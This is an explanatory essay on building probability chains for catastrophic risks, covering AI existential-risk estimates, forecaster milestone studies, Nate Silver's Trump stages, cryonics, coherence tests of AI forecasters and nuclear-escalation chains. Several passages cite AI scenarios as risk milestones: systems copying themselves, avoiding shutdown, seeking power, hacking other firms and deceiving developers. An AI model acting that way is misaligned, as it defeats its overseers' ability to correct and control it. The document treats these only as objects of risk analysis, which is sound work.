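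Copying makes a catastrophe almost seven times as likely in this example, but most of the risk still comes from the route without copying, because copying probably won't happen. Analysts should therefore pay more attention to routes that bypass a milestone when the milestone is unlikely.

The mistake also leads to bad decisions. A perfect barrier against copying would cut the risk only from 4.7% to 3%, assuming it changed nothing else, but an analyst who thought copying was required would expect the barrier to remove the risk entirely.

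Leaving out alternative routes underestimates the probability of the outcome by more when the chain is longer. If four milestones each have a 70% chance, given the ones before, the chance of reaching all four is 24%. But if the process still continues one time in three after a missed milestone, each stage has an 80% chance of leading to the next, and the total is 41%.

Sienicki and Sienicki find the same fault in models that multiply an AI system's capability, autonomy, outside access and persistence into a single risk score. If any factor is zero, the score is zero. Yet a person can misuse a system that has little autonomy, and one action can do lasting damage after the system has stopped running.

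To check whether a milestone is required, the analyst can assume it never occurs and try to describe another way of reaching the outcome. If there is one, the analyst can widen the milestone to cover it. For example, "the system gains enough influence to cause a catastrophe, by whatever means" is much closer to a required step than "the system copies itself". But the wider milestone is much harder to test and harder to estimate, so it is often better to keep the narrow one and add the missing routes.

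### Adding the routes that bypass a milestone

Sienicki and Sienicki do this for existential risk from AI. They let C stand for a specified catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and E for any of their three permanent outcomes. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(E and not C)

The first term covers disasters from which humanity never recovers. The second covers permanent losses that happen without the disaster, and anyone who leaves it out assumes it is zero.

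Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second term. Governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as voters, workers and customers. If AI takes over more of that work, institutions may have less reason to do what people want, and people may have fewer ways to compel them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand over important decisions, lose meaningful control, and finally lose the means of getting it back. People who hand over decisions may still keep the right to overrule or replace the systems, so anyone arguing for this route has to explain why people would lose those options for good.

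They give no probabilities, so their work shows that the second term exists but not that it is large. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of occurring, and the chance of permanent loss is 20% if it occurs and 2% if it doesn't. The first term is 10% × 20% = 2.0%, and the second is 90% × 2% = 1.8%. Leaving out gradual disempowerment would then omit almost half of the 3.8% total risk.

Splitting the risk this way can also keep readers from mistaking a rise in P(E|C), the probability of permanent loss given a catastrophe, for a rise in the overall risk of permanent loss through catastrophe. For example, a safety measure might cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, mostly by preventing disasters from which humanity would have recovered. The overall risk would fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, but P(E|C) would rise from 20% to 37.5% because the remaining catastrophes would be worse on average.

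Unlike these two terms, routes defined by their causes, such as misuse, accidents and competition between companies, can overlap, so adding their probabilities may count the same disaster twice. If three routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, their probabilities add up to 30%. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is 27% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together.

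### Listing failures or listing successes

Carlsmith's best-known estimate of AI risk multiplies the probabilities of six premises that together describe a catastrophe. Two reviewers, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forecaster Eli Lifland, objected that such a list pushes estimates down. One can equally list what has to go right, so that catastrophe happens if anything on the list fails.

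People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability because it feels overconfident. Someone who never goes above 80% will put the chance of a catastrophe that requires six failures at 26% or less. If the same person instead lists six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe and gives each of them 80%, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

Lifland added that a list of failures encourages readers to picture one or a few AI systems, when safety may require that nobody releases a dangerous one. If twenty developers each have a 95% chance of never doing so, independently of one another, the chance that none of them ever does is only 36%. Lifland compared the task to a strategy board game, where good players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position might include an agreement among the leading developers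 to slow down, and trustworthy systems that could help stop dangerous ones.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future is too broad a task, because it would require judgements about people misusing well-behaved AI, mediocre futures with no obvious catastrophe, and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of this lay outside the project, but still thought it important to ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

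Another reason to keep the usual framing is that a list of successes can also treat optional steps as required, which exaggerates the danger. The world might avoid catastrophe without solving the alignment problem, for example if governments blocked the most dangerous systems or if those systems turned out to be weaker than expected. Including each of these alternative routes to safety lowers the estimated risk.

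A list of failures doesn't always lead to a low estimate, either. Lifland used Carlsmith's six premises and got 30%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. Lifland put the probability of any AI-caused existential catastrophe, including by routes outside the premises, at about 35–40%. The most useful check is to make both lists and see whether the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%. If they don't, the analyst has misjudged a step or missed a route.

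The two framings also appeared in the 2023 project. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group began its case by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the group's position.

### Asking experts for milestones

McCaslin and colleagues, who worked with the same institute, wanted to find the milestones from which people could learn the most about the risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise this probability a lot. The person chose the best event and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. The interviewer and the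 person then repeated these steps for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

The result is a conditional tree, which branches on whether each milestone occurs. Unlike a single chain, it includes the branches where a milestone doesn't occur, so the analyst can still account for routes to the outcome that bypass it. Milestones don't have to cause the outcome, and some are only signs that the world is more dangerous than people thought.

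The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team used the results and rankings by people familiar with the experts' views to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven experts answered a few each.

To measure how informative a milestone is, the researchers calculated how much uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which for a probability *p* is:

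H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and greatest at 50%. If U is extinction and M is the milestone, the value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after learning whether M happened:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(M) × H(P(U|M)) + P(not M) × H(P(U|not M))]

Dividing by H(P(U)) gives the percentage of the person's uncertainty about U that the milestone would remove, where 100% means it would leave no uncertainty.

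One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the administrative warning shot at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the warning shot occurred. That branch contributes 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the person's total risk. The score is 25% even though the event is very unlikely, while a likely event that didn't change the extinction estimate would score zero.

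The table shows the average scores for some of the milestones.

| Milestone | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
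| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad exam | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters learned most from concrete harm, and the experts from evidence about alignment. Both groups ranked the administrative warning shot first among the 2030 milestones. But one superforecaster, who scored it at 25%, accounts for most of that group's average, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between individual milestones was statistically significant.

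The method has better support. Among questions due by 2030, superforecasters found questions from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Even so, the experts' 2030 milestones reduced the experts' uncertainty by an average of only 0.6%, compared with 5.9% for their later milestones.

Seven superforecasters also gave probabilities for every combination of four milestones: the warning shot, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking system. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It rose more than tenfold if all four milestones occurred and fell to about 0.3% if none did. They therefore thought extinction could happen without any of the four, and a chain that required any of them would have left out that risk.

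### Which milestones have occurred

The institute put four of the milestones on public forecasting platforms: the warning shot, the million deaths, the power-seeking system, and revenue from deep learning doubling every two years until 2030. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* listed none of them as resolved. The study's earliest question, about AI doing research and writing software unaided, is due in 2026, but it was not among the four. Most of the other questions are due in 2030 or later.

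At least one milestone seems to have been met already, if its tests are read strictly. The experts put the chance of a deception milestone being met by 2030 at 66%, and the superforecasters put it at 32%. One of its three tests is that a top AI company publicly reports deceptive behaviour by one of its own leading models, and companies have published such reports. This may be another test that is easier to meet than the idea behind it, since the expert who proposed the milestone had in mind a system that did something harmful after release.

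The power-seeking milestone is harder to judge. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* requires credible reports that developers tried to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $5 million, after it did something such as hacking or copying itself. If a model breaks into another firm's computers and its developer stops that run but keeps using the model, it is unclear whether the developer has tried to disable the system.

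Public forecasts are of little help. In January 2025, 16 people on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gave the warning shot a 7.9% chance. In December 2025, a handful of traders on Manifold's question of the same name gave it a 34% chance.

### Different people need different milestones

The 2023 project looked for milestones that would bring the concerned and sceptical groups closer together, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group would learn most from progress or failure in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from near-term economic effects.

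One of the best shared milestones was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while a negative one would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. The institute expected one of its top milestones to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants.

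The groups could also draw different lessons from the same disaster. Experts in the later study said that the administrative warning shot would nearly double their estimates of extinction risk. A reader asked why it wouldn't lower them by frightening governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the concerned group in the 2023 project had expected this effect from a series of worsening disasters that killed many people or did great damage. The experts may have thought that frozen bank accounts would provoke a weaker response than deaths.

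## Estimating each step given the steps before it

The most common error in estimating a step is to use the probability it seems to have today, without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The analyst in the border dispute made this error by forgetting to condition on war. It is harder to avoid in longer chains, because by the fourth or fifth step the analyst has to imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened.

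### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, argued in an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and six halves multiplied together come to about 2%.

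By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four steps. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, which he later did. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, then put his chance at about 75%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about the case that month and named the error the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". He accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objected to the 25%.

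Correcting that figure alone would not have made Trump the favourite. Silver's estimates implied a one-in-sixteen chance that Trump would pass the first four stages, so using 75% for the remaining stages combined raises his overall chance from 1.6% to only 4.7%. Even 75% is not quite the number Silver should have used, because bettors in March knew how many delegates Trump had and which rivals were left, whereas a forecaster in August had to average over every way he could pass four stages, including narrowly.

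Silver, however, said that the 2% was only his "subjective odds" expressed as a percentage, with no statistical model behind it, as David Morris reported in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (2016). The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, and Silver thought there was too little history to build a model on. Sam Wang, who published his own poll-based forecasts, instead blamed Silver for going beyond the polls, which he said had long pointed to Trump (*Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, 2016). If Wang is right, Silver's estimates for the early steps were also too low, and better conditioning would have fixed only part of the problem.

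### How stages drive an estimate down

Yudkowsky mainly objected that people multiply unconditional probabilities. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of the field. Knowing that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have happened may not be enough to avoid this mistake, because Yudkowsky thought people change their minds far less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen.

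*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) provides experimental support for this. Participants were shown two bags containing known mixtures of blue and orange balls. A computer picked a bag at random and drew a ball from it, and the participants estimated the chance that it had picked each bag. Some saw the ball's colour before they answered, while others had to imagine that it was, say, blue. Those who only imagined the colour made errors more than 50% larger, and their answers moved too little in response to the evidence. Most of the economists the researchers surveyed had expected imagining the evidence to make no difference or to help.

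In a chain, people who update too little leave their estimate of each later step too close to its unconditional value. The experiment shows that people make this error even when they have all the relevant numbers in front of them. It doesn't show how large the error would be for an election or a war, which are much more complicated problems than the bags.

Yudkowsky also warned that people overlook other ways of reaching a stage, which is the problem of optional steps again. He didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. The Arbital article notes, however, that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never took place as a separate contest. Silver had halved his estimate by counting that stage as another coin toss.

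His remaining complaint was that people prefer middling probabilities. To match the markets in March, a forecaster had to give Trump roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Without a market to support them, those numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who knew that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. But as with Carlsmith's six premises, a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage gets a lower overall probability with each stage added, and after twenty stages it is about 1% at most. Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

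He concluded that nobody should reason this way. The same complaints apply to probability chains about AI, such as Carlsmith's and one by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders.

### Is it really a fallacy?

The multiplication rule is true for any number of steps, so a long chain is not a mistake in itself. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the numbers is wrong or the chain has left out a route. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss a chain without finding the faulty number.

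Yudkowsky's harshest example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether future technology could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he pointed out that these probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had included only one route to revival, scanning the brain and running it as a simulation, because he thought no other was at all likely. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance.

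Kaufman conceded some of the criticism. His first version included so many categories of "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure, and he later corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb what they would mean, which he considered a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he denied looking for a low answer. He wanted cryonics to work, and before calculating, he had decided how high the result must be for him to sign up.

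Kaufman still thought the method was good. Businesses use it to predict how many people will become customers by estimating the share who continue at each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But businesses have an advantage because they can watch thousands of people go through every step. Evidence from forecasting tournaments is more relevant. One person in the discussion, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

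People can also overestimate a risk by adding up many routes to it. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a 0.5% chance, for a total of 5%. Someone reluctant to go below 5% for any single route will get a total of 50%. In a smaller example from Kaufman, a person who assigns 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China must think war of some kind is more than 50% likely, unless the two wars would only ever come together. A list of routes to catastrophe therefore deserves as much suspicion as a list of obstacles. One remedy is to estimate the total first and then divide it among the routes.

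### One unknown fact behind several steps

Tim van Gelder, responding to Yudkowsky's argument, described a safe with ten locks and a burglar who has a 90% chance of picking each one. If the locks are independent, the burglar has about a 35% chance of opening the safe, but people reportedly tend to guess much higher. Van Gelder suggested that their intuition may be sensible, because someone who watched a real burglar open nine locks would conclude that the burglar was very skilled and would almost certainly open the tenth.

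The burglar's skill is a shared hidden factor, an unknown fact that makes several steps likely or unlikely together. In a chain about nuclear war, it might be how much risk a country's leaders will accept. In a chain about AI, it might be how hard it is to control very capable systems.

Suppose an outcome requires four steps, and an analyst thinks the world is equally likely to be "easy", where each step has a 90% chance, or "hard", where each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%.

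The correct method is to work out the chain separately for each kind of world and then average the results:

P(all four) = 50% × 0.9⁴ + 50% × 0.1⁴ = 33%

The answer is more than five times as high, although nothing about the individual steps has changed. The conditional probabilities show why.

| Step | Chance that the world is easy, given the steps so far | Chance of this step | Chance of reaching and completing this step |
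|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 33% |

After one success, the world is 90% likely to be easy, because successes are nine times as common in easy worlds. The second step therefore has a 90% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 82% chance of success. After three successes, the fourth step has about a 90% chance, and an analyst who still estimates 50% has ignored almost all the evidence from the earlier steps.

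Within each world the four steps are independent, and none causes the next. An early success is only evidence about which world this is, as with Heckman's first kind of urn, so preventing it would not make the world any harder.

A weaker hidden factor has a smaller effect. If each step has a 70% chance in easy worlds and a 30% chance in hard ones, the chance that all the steps happen is 12%, about double the product of their average chances.

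Kaufman's figures gave roughly a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if this surprising outcome occurred, it might be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had conditioned each figure on the earlier ones, but the commenter doubted that anyone could trace the effects of such a surprise through about thirty probabilities.

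Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later step, so an analyst who has learned from Silver's mistake should not simply raise every later number. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 20% chance, and a company has a 50% chance of later releasing a more dangerous system without proper tests. Multiplying these gives 10%. But if the accident would lead to strict controls that cut the chance of such a release to 20%, the probability of both is 4%.

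### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a carefully conditioned chain gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the law of total probability to this problem. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A published risk estimate gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if the argument A behind the estimate is correct. Suppose a chain of conditional probabilities puts the risk at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the chain is wrong in a way that makes the risk 10%. The overall estimate is then 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 10%, or about 0.6%, six times the chain's estimate.

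More than four-fifths of that 0.6% comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong. Refining the steps further would barely change the total, so the analyst would do better to look for a missing route or a hidden factor. Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall estimate becomes just over one in a million.

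An analyst can estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. An analyst who is 99% sure of the theory, 97% sure of the model if the theory holds, and 99% sure of the calculations should be about 95% sure of the whole argument.

Those figures are not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Many such errors would hardly change a risk estimate,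 so these rates are only a rough guide to how often a chain is badly wrong.

When an argument puts the risk close to zero, doubt about the argument usually raises the estimate, because nearly any alternative is higher. Doubt can also lower a moderate estimate. If the chain had given 30% instead of 0.1%, the same doubts would have brought it down to 29%. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can reduce the doubt, but never remove it completely.

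The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know this accurately. In the example, changing it from 10% to 1% would lower the overall estimate from 0.6% to about 0.15%, and changing it to 50% would raise the estimate to 2.6%. Two people can therefore agree on every step of a chain and still disagree widely about the risk, because they have different views of what the world is like if the chain is wrong.

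### Checks on a finished chain

Before estimating a step, it helps to write down the earlier steps as if they had already happened. A forecaster using Silver's list might begin, "It is March 2016, Trump has won New Hampshire, and most of his rivals have dropped out." The forecaster should then ask what could explain these events before estimating the chance that Trump wins enough delegates.

A voting experiment suggests that this kind of prompt helps people notice some of what they would otherwise miss. In *Cognitive Limitations* (2023), Niederle and Vespa describe a jar with seven red balls and three blue ones, from which a computer draws one. The participant and two other committee members vote on its colour, and the participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One of the other members always votes red, and the second always votes for the true colour. The participant's vote therefore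 matters only when those two disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so the best vote is blue.

Only about 15% of participants work this out. Telling them that their vote will count only if the others disagree raises the share to 54%, even though they still haven't seen the other votes. In a similar version where participants see the other votes first, about three-quarters of those whose vote matters get it right. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, attribute mistakes like this largely to people's failure to imagine themselves in situations that haven't happened yet.

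It may also help to estimate the step on the assumption that the earlier ones failed. In the experiment with the two bags, Aina and colleagues asked another group to answer for both colours side by side. This removed the whole disadvantage of having to imagine the ball when the bags were mirror images of each other, but the disadvantage remained when they weren't.

Molly recommends comparing the product with a direct estimate when working with experts. This comparison is also worth making for just the later part of a chain. Silver's 2% may have looked reasonable in 2015, but he could also have asked whether he would bet three to one against Trump if Trump had already survived four stages.

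Merging and splitting steps can reveal a preference for middling numbers. Someone who gives 50% to each of Silver's last two stages should give 25% to the merged step, "Trump wins the nomination once the field has narrowed". Someone who gives the merged step 50% as well is reacting to the number of questions. If a step with an 81% chance is split into two parts with a 90% chance each, someone who gives 80% to each part will end up with 64% for the whole step.

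### Coherence tests of AI forecasters

The last check is whether a set of estimates obeys the rules of probability. Researchers can run it on a large scale with language models, which will answer thousands of related questions. But estimates can pass this check and still be wrong, as Silver's case shows. His numbers were coherent, since six probabilities of 50% multiply to about 2%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten consistency rules, including the multiplication rule for two and three steps. They counted an answer as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the two-step test on 41% of cases based on prediction-market questions and 66% of cases based on news stories.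 It failed the three-step test on 30% and 54% of cases, respectively.

The two-step test was also one of the best guides to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and what happened, and its correlation with inconsistency on this test was as high as 0.92. One likely reason is that vague forecasts rarely pass the test. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the law of total probability but breaks the multiplication rule, which would put the chance of both events at 25%. Better models also tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to fit particular rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

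In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a small model trained on forecasting had 15% fewer violations, by one measure, on the same set of checks. It improved most at respecting the limits on the probability that two events both happen, but became worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

The best models in 2026 do much better, at least on problems with known answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, it asked for the probability of an outcome, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of what their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek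 V4-Pro were less consistent, however the question was worded. For Haiku and Gemini, the gaps were widest when the evidence was verbal and the outcome required several linked claims to be true, conditions similar to those in a risk chain.

In every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors, but the gap did not show which answer was more accurate. When Gemini was badly inconsistent, the figure built up from its parts was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer was more accurate on average. Potash's results therefore give no general reason to prefer either a chain or a direct estimate.

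A model's estimates depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three somewhat older models on related forecasts. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke almost every probability rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. Anyone using a model to estimate a chain should ask for all the steps together, although a model that can see its earlier answers may simply make the later ones fit.

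Probability estimates are harder to keep coherent when events are linked. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns and calculated the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against their stated probabilities. The profit ranged from about 0.2% of the money staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. In further tests on the most coherent model, adding questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the profit, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

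An analyst whose chain fails one of these tests can adjust the numbers until they fit or revisit the reasoning behind them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Moving a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. The researchers then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind each group of related forecasts and revise those forecasts together. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. The researchers did not test conditional probabilities, but their result suggests that when the steps of a chain disagree, the analyst should find out which reason was wrong before changing any numbers.

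## Worked chains for nuclear escalation

When forecasters publish the probability of every step, anyone can recalculate the chain and see which numbers most affect the result. Three groups have published these probabilities, one for the war in Ukraine, one for a set of invented crises, and one for a nuclear exchange between the United States and China.

### From Ukraine to London

In the autumn of 2022, as Russian forces lost ground in Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London. Seven forecasters answered each question. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest.

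| Step | Within a month | Within a year | Range of yearly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% | 0.5% to 42% |
| Nuclear conflict then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% | 0.001% to 40% |
| London is then hit | 14% | 23% | 1% to 99.85% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% | |

The time window restarts at each step, so the 0.36% covers events that could take up to three years and is not a one-year risk.

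Two of the steps also don't quite match. The spread question covered nuclear conflict anywhere beyond Ukraine, but the London question was conditional on the conflict having reached NATO. If one in five such conflicts never reached NATO, the total would fall to 0.29%.

The chain leaves out wider nuclear conflicts that start some other way. The forecasters put the chance of one within a year at about 0.13% if Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The total chance of a wider conflict was therefore 16% × 9.6% + 84% × 0.13%, or about 1.7%, and more than nine-tenths of it came from the case where Russia did use one there.

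*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, by Metaculus' professional forecasters, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% and gave an accident or false alarm as the most likely cause of escalation. This figure is close to the 0.36% for London, but the two estimates cover different outcomes over different periods, and those outcomes would probably come about in different ways.

Samotsvety also asked directly for the chance that London would be hit in October. The answer was 0.066%, more than three times the 0.019% from multiplying the monthly steps. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the forecast, had expected the chain to give the higher figure because it allowed more time. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a reader pointed out that the direct question also covered attacks that didn't begin with Ukraine. But the forecasters put that risk at 0.006%, so adding it raises the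 chain's total to only 0.025%.

The same reader multiplied each person's answers along the chain and found that four of the seven had given direct estimates 8 to 48 times as high as the result. Sempere replied that the group had worked fast, like an emergency response team, and that dropping the extreme answers removed the worst of them. He trusted the chain more than the direct answers because people have little intuition for probabilities below 1%.

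Dropping the extreme answers to each question and averaging the rest, however, ignores how each forecaster's answers are linked across questions, which is the same mistake as overlooking a shared hidden factor. Multiplying each forecaster's yearly answers first gives seven totals, ranging from one in 400 million to 3.4%. Their plain average is about 0.8%, twice the published figure, mainly because one forecaster gave high answers to all three questions.

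Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. One forecaster gave the conflict a 1.5% chance of spreading and London a 99.85% chance of being hit if it did. Another put these chances at 40% and 1%. The first may have pictured an all-out war between Russia and NATO, and the second a small strike just outside Ukraine.

### Can a nuclear war stay limited?

In March 2022 the group had used a different chain. It gave a 0.067% chance that a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would kill at least one person within a month, and an 18% chance that London would be hit if that happened. J. Peter Scoblic, who studies nuclear weapons and prediction at the think tank New America, objected most strongly to the 18%. It implied an 82% chance that London would not be hit, and therefore that leaders could probably contain a nuclear war. Strategists have argued about this since the early Cold War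 with almost no evidence to settle it.

Scoblic thought 50% was a reasonable starting point and settled on 65%. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political and administrative centres, and each side would have a reason to fire before it lost its weapons on the ground. He also cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said his command's annual exercise always ends in global nuclear war.

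He also wanted the chain to start earlier, with conventional fighting between NATO and Russia, which he was 95% sure would come before any nuclear exchange between them. This step is slightly easier to estimate because the two sides have a long record of confronting each other without going to war, and Londoners could treat the start of fighting as a warning to leave. He gave a 5% chance of such a war within a year, a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear, and a 65% chance that London would then be hit. Multiplied together, these give 0.8%, compared with about 0.14% from Samotsvety's yearly figures.

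Misha Yagudin and Sempere replied for the group that a hard question doesn't need an answer near 50%. They listed four possible outcomes: a single accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places such as London. Someone with no idea which would happen should give each 25%, and fear of retaliation would push the estimate for escalation lower. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how one divides the outcomes. Splitting containment into one battlefield, one region, the whole of Ukraine and so on could make the estimate for escalation as low as one wanted.

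He was right that we can learn nothing about how leaders would behave by counting outcomes. The case for a low estimate therefore rests entirely on the argument about retaliation, which is serious, but the incentive to fire first counts against it.

Scoblic's estimate of a Londoner's risk of death was about 15 times Yagudin and Sempere's, and they also thought they could explain most of the gap without settling this question. They said that Scoblic doubted people would get out of the city in time, which nearly tripled the risk, and that he started from an earlier estimate of the risk of nuclear war by Luisa Rodríguez. They thought her figure was too high because she had taken a simple average of other people's forecasts. But their explanation did not address the move from 18% to 65%, which multiplies the risk by 3.6, more than any other step.

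Samotsvety's October post later misreported Scoblic's 5% chance of a conventional war within a year as his chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. The error made his monthly risk to London look like 3.2%, nearly 50 times his actual estimate.

Forecasters for the Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* addressed the same question that autumn, and their estimate fell between the other two. If Russia used a nuclear weapon, they gave an 11% chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days and a 5% chance of a nuclear war between the two countries that killed at least a million people. If every such war included an American strike, the chance of war given a strike would be about 45%. About two of these forecasters had also worked on the October forecast, so the groups were not fully independent.

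### What one quiet year proves

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the year after the October forecast. A 16% forecast implies an 84% chance of that outcome, so the outcome alone does not show that 16% was far too high.

Suppose a rival forecaster had said 1%. That forecast gave a quiet year a 99% probability, compared with 84% under the first forecast, so a quiet year favours the rival by only 99 to 84. Anyone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by 54% to 46%. About 18 separate forecasts like this, each followed by a quiet year, would be needed to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in the rival's favour.

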